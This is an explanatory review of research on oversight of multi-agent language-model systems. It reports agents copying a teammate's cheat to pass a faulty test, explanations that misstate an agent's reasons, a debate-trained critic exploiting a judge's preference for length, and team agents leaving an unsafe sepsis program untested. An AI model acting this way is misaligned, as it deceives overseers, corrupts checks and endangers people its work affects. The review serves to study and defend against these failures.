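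An explanation can make an AI agent more likely to accept a wrong answer. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) looked at questions on which GPT-4o was easily swayed. The model adopted a wrong answer 22.6 percentage points more often when the answer came with reasoning specific to the question than when it came alone.

Agents may also agree in words only. In *Silent Dissent* (2026), scripted colleagues all gave the same wrong answer. In three of the four models tested, agents that gave in still represented their original premise internally. Because these agents did not write down their objection, the other agents could not respond to it.

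*Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) offers a formula for when this matters. Discussion can overturn a wrong majority only if agents withhold their dissent at a rate below

c* = γ / (γ + a)

where γ is the net rate at which agents correct themselves towards the right answer, and a is the rate at which they internalise a stated answer. If γ is 0.1 and a is 0.3, discussion can succeed only if agents keep quiet less than a quarter of the time. Telling agents not to withhold dissent increased the benefit of discussion.

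### A team in which nobody checked the whole

Those experiments used questions with right answers. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) gave agents tasks that required them to trade safety against cost. All the agents in a team ran on the same Claude model and had the same goals.

In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The program had to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000. No program could do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Treating only 27 of them, the minimum needed to reach 95 per cent, would cost 27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500 = $144,500, or $1,445 per patient.

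The researchers compared a single agent with a team of nine, in which a manager split the program into eight parts and gave each to a coder. They ran both setups about 30 times per model and measured the share of sepsis cases that the program caught. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's program caught a share 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and five points or less for the other two. But on a second task, building a news recommender that limits misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, three points. The researchers could not have predicted how a model's teams would behave by testing the model alone.

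Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it missed patients, and try to fix it. Some noticed the harm but treated it as outside their part of the job.

The researchers then tried several ways to close the gap. The table shows each method's average gain over the ordinary team in the sepsis task, across all five models. The last column shows how much of that gain remained after accounting for whether agents tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it.

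| Arrangement | Gain in cases caught (percentage points) | Gain not explained by testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Team with both a lead and a document | 31.8 | 12.0 |

The group chat let coders raise problems with everyone, but it helped only some models, and its average gain was not statistically significant. Mutual critique was also unreliable. Reviews by dedicated reviewers, other coders or the manager did not close the gap, even when reviewers were told to check the safety of the whole program. The gap also remained when coders had to report safety concerns to the manager, and when every coder was told that they were personally responsible for safety.

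The manager made one of the eight coders the safety lead, responsible for the safety of the whole program. The lead could change any file without having to persuade the coder who had written it. This suggests the team needed someone with the authority to act on concerns more than it needed another place to discuss them.

The safety document explained what the whole program had to do to be safe. The manager wrote it before dividing up the work, and every coder received a copy. Coders didn't test the program any more often, but they seem to have made more cautious choices in their own parts. The document alone helped a little, but not consistently. Combining it with a lead worked most reliably in both tasks, although Opus 4.6 teams still built a recommender that scored eight points below the single agent's.

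The reason for the gap is less certain than the gap itself. A language model judged from the transcripts whether agents had tested, noticed and fixed problems. It had access to each run's outcome, which could have biased its judgements, although it had to support them with quotations. In the recommender task, these behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap in only one model. All the models were versions of Claude.

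### Why rejecting a mistake may not correct it

Even if one agent catches another's mistake, the rest of the team may copy it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on cheating with 20,111 agents in all, most of them using OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions told agents not to use tricks to pass the test and to report any task they couldn't complete. In the team experiments, agents could open a file of their teammates' code, usually with a label showing whether the system had accepted or rejected it.

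When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated, but in teams, 94 per cent of those that saw an accepted cheat cheated too. The results below show what happened when Vaid changed the label or added a warning. They come from several experiments, so small differences between rows mean little.

| What agents saw | Agents that cheated (per cent) |
|---|---|
| An accepted cheat | 96 |
| An accepted cheat, with a line saying that an audit had reversed the decision | 68 |
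| A cheat that an AI reviewer had assessed and almost always rejected | 34 |
| A cheat with no label | 64 |
| A cheat with no label, and a warning in the team chat | 21 |
| An accepted cheat, and a warning in the team chat | 82 |

The AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet a third of the agents that saw its decisions still cheated. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat shows agents that cheating is allowed and how to do it. Rejecting the cheat removes the permission but leaves the code in the file for others to copy. Vaid did not test whether removing the code would reduce cheating.

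The warnings in the chat included a reason as well as a verdict, by naming the faulty test and the rule against cheating. When one teammate had cheated and the code had no label, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 did after one warning, and 2 did after two warnings. A reason had almost no effect when an honest agent left it in a note in the file of accepted code instead of the chat. With the note, 78 of 84 agents still cheated, compared with 81 without it.

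The models varied widely. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid recommends that systems accept code only after it passes hidden tests, and that honest agents' warnings reach the team before then. The experiments covered only programming tasks with a faulty test, and in most of them Vaid planted the first cheat.

### What agents say, believe and do

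An agent's explanation may also sound honest but be a poor guide to its behaviour. A single model can explain itself unfaithfully, and an agent in a group has more to explain because its actions depend on what it expects the others to do.

*TriEx* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied this in poker games between language models and simple programs with fixed strategies. Before each move, an agent stated its reasons in a set format. It also kept a profile of each opponent, scoring traits such as aggressiveness. The researchers could then compare what the agent said, what it believed about its opponents and what it did.

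In the first round of betting, when players see only their own cards, most explanations fitted the move and the facts of the game. After shared cards appeared on the table, many more explanations contradicted the facts, gave implausible reasons or left out relevant beliefs. Wang and colleagues call these explanations "rationalized", but that word may be too strong, because an agent that made an honest mistake in calculating its odds would also give an explanation that didn't fit the facts.

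The opponent profiles did affect play. When the researchers changed one score and nothing else, the agent's move changed about a quarter of the time, and nearly nine in ten of those changes were in the expected direction.

Wang and colleagues also asked six language models to audit the agents. The auditors' ratings of the explanations correlated only moderately (0.29 to 0.39) with a rule-based check of the moves. But when asked a simpler question, whether an agent had overestimated or underestimated an opponent's trait, they were right 94.8 to 99.9 per cent of the time. Their audits of explanations became less reliable after the shared cards appeared, when the explanations also got worse.

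Agents' statements about responsibility can be equally uninformative. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026), two agents searched for food together along a line of nine locations. Locations further along had more food but a greater risk of predator attack. Each agent chose a location, the pair went to the midpoint between their choices, and both then divided the credit or blame for the outcome. The researchers gave 800 agents cautious, neutral or risk-seeking personalities and compared them with 764 people who had done the same task.

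Like people, the agents moved towards their partners' choices. People who gave more weight to their partner's results also tended to be less self-serving when they divided credit and blame (a correlation of −0.25). The correlation was weaker among agents, at −0.15, and fell to −0.04 (not statistically significant) once the researchers accounted for how far apart the partners' choices were. Agents that shared blame generously were therefore not noticeably more accommodating. The contrast with people is modest, since a correlation of −0.25 accounts for only about 6 per cent of the variation, and the study tested only one model, Llama 3.3. Despite these limits, Okada and colleagues warn against relying on such self-reports to oversee teams of agents.

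### Two agents argue before a judge

Another approach is to give a second agent an incentive to attack the first one's explanation. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018 under the name "AI safety via debate". Two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a person or a weaker AI system decides who is right. The judge only has to recognise the flaw in a clever argument when the opponent points it out, rather than find it alone.

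*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this on little-known scientific and technological developments, such as research on mirror life. Judges chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. People's accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. When a single AI system argued for one answer instead, their accuracy did not improve (51.3 per cent before, 48.8 per cent after).

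This is encouraging, but guessing alone would be right half the time. The people who read debates started below that level, so they had more room to improve than those who heard only one side. Results with weaker AI judges were mixed. Debate improved GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, a drop that was not quite statistically significant.

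In many earlier experiments where debate succeeded, only the debaters could read the source material, as *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) points out. Debate may have helped there only by passing on facts that the judge lacked. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, gave the judge all the material. One agent solved a coding or logic problem, and a critic said whether it agreed and why. The critic helped the judge in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, which tended to summarise the criticism instead of checking it. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. Five pairings are too few for a general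 rule, but the results suggest that one good critique may be enough if the judge checks it.

Debate can also help train a model. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), the same model learned to play two roles, Alice and Bob. Alice solved a mathematics problem, and Bob criticised her solution. A weaker judge voted eight times on whether Alice was right. If six votes went to Alice, she received a reward of 0.75 and Bob received 0.25.

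Without Bob, Alice learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, and her accuracy fell as training continued. With Bob, the judge remained reliable for much longer and Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak of 74.7 per cent. Her peak was 72.6 per cent without Bob and 77.3 per cent when an answer key replaced the judge, so debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap between those two figures.

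Bob also had a reason to mislead the judge. In early trials, his criticisms grew longer until he won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by limiting him to 150 words, though they note the limit can leave too little room for a clear argument. They expect training through debate to teach models to exploit the judge unless developers add such restrictions.

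All three studies used questions with known answers. A critic can't work out what a user meant just by arguing well, but it could point out an assumption that the user can check, such as that the calendar assistant still assumes the user is taking a course on Fridays.

### What to show the person outside the team

Somebody still has to decide how much of the agents' conversation a user sees. Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026), in *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, interviewed 13 people at a large technology company who had built multi-agent systems and used them at work. They disagreed about whom transparency was for:

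- **Developers.** Several wanted detailed logs for finding faults. One wanted to know at every moment what an agent knew, because a decision could go wrong there. Another thought it was too early to design transparency for ordinary users.
- **Users.** One interviewee recommended a simple account of how the system works and its pros and cons. Another wanted products to list what they can't do. Suggestions for showing the agents' work included a group chat that users could scroll through and a diagram of who passed what to whom.
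- **Auditors.** People who worked under strict rules wanted to trace which data an agent had used and how it had reached its answer.

The "catch-22" is that people need transparency to trust a system, but may not ask for it until they have seen that the system works. Another interviewee said that developers usually think about transparency only when something goes wrong, and by then the information they need may be missing. The study covered only people at one company who could build such systems, so it doesn't show what other users would want or understand.

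A full log of nine agents' work would be too long for most users to read, but a summary could leave out something important. For example, it could report that every coder had finished and every reviewer had approved, without mentioning that nobody had tested the whole program.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems*, propose recording what each agent currently takes to be true and why. They use "belief" for any stored claim that guides an agent's actions. If the hostel's assistants worked this way, one of them might store this record:

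| Part of the record | Example |
|---|---|
| Belief | Ruth can't work late shifts |
| Strength | 0.9 |
| Uncertainty | 0.2 |
| Evidence | A message from Tom's assistant |
| Reliability of the source | 0.5 |
| Vulnerability to manipulation | 0.3 |

Ruth could see at once that the belief was wrong and where it came from. A filter would also block poorly supported changes that exploited a vulnerable belief. The system would give less weight to agreement among agents that relied on the same source or seemed to be coordinating, so the claim about Ruth would not look better supported if Leila's assistant repeated it.

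In 400 tests of attacks on an agent's tools and memory, unprotected agents chose the attacker's tool 6.5 per cent of the time, and a prototype of the filter blocked every such choice. But the tests did not cover honest misunderstandings, and nobody used the records to correct a team. Li and colleagues also acknowledge a threat to privacy, because a system that records which of a user's beliefs are easy to change could help someone manipulate that user.

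A language model would fill in these records, so they could be as unfaithful as any other explanation. Developers could test them as Wang and colleagues tested the poker profiles, by changing a recorded belief and checking whether the agent acts differently.
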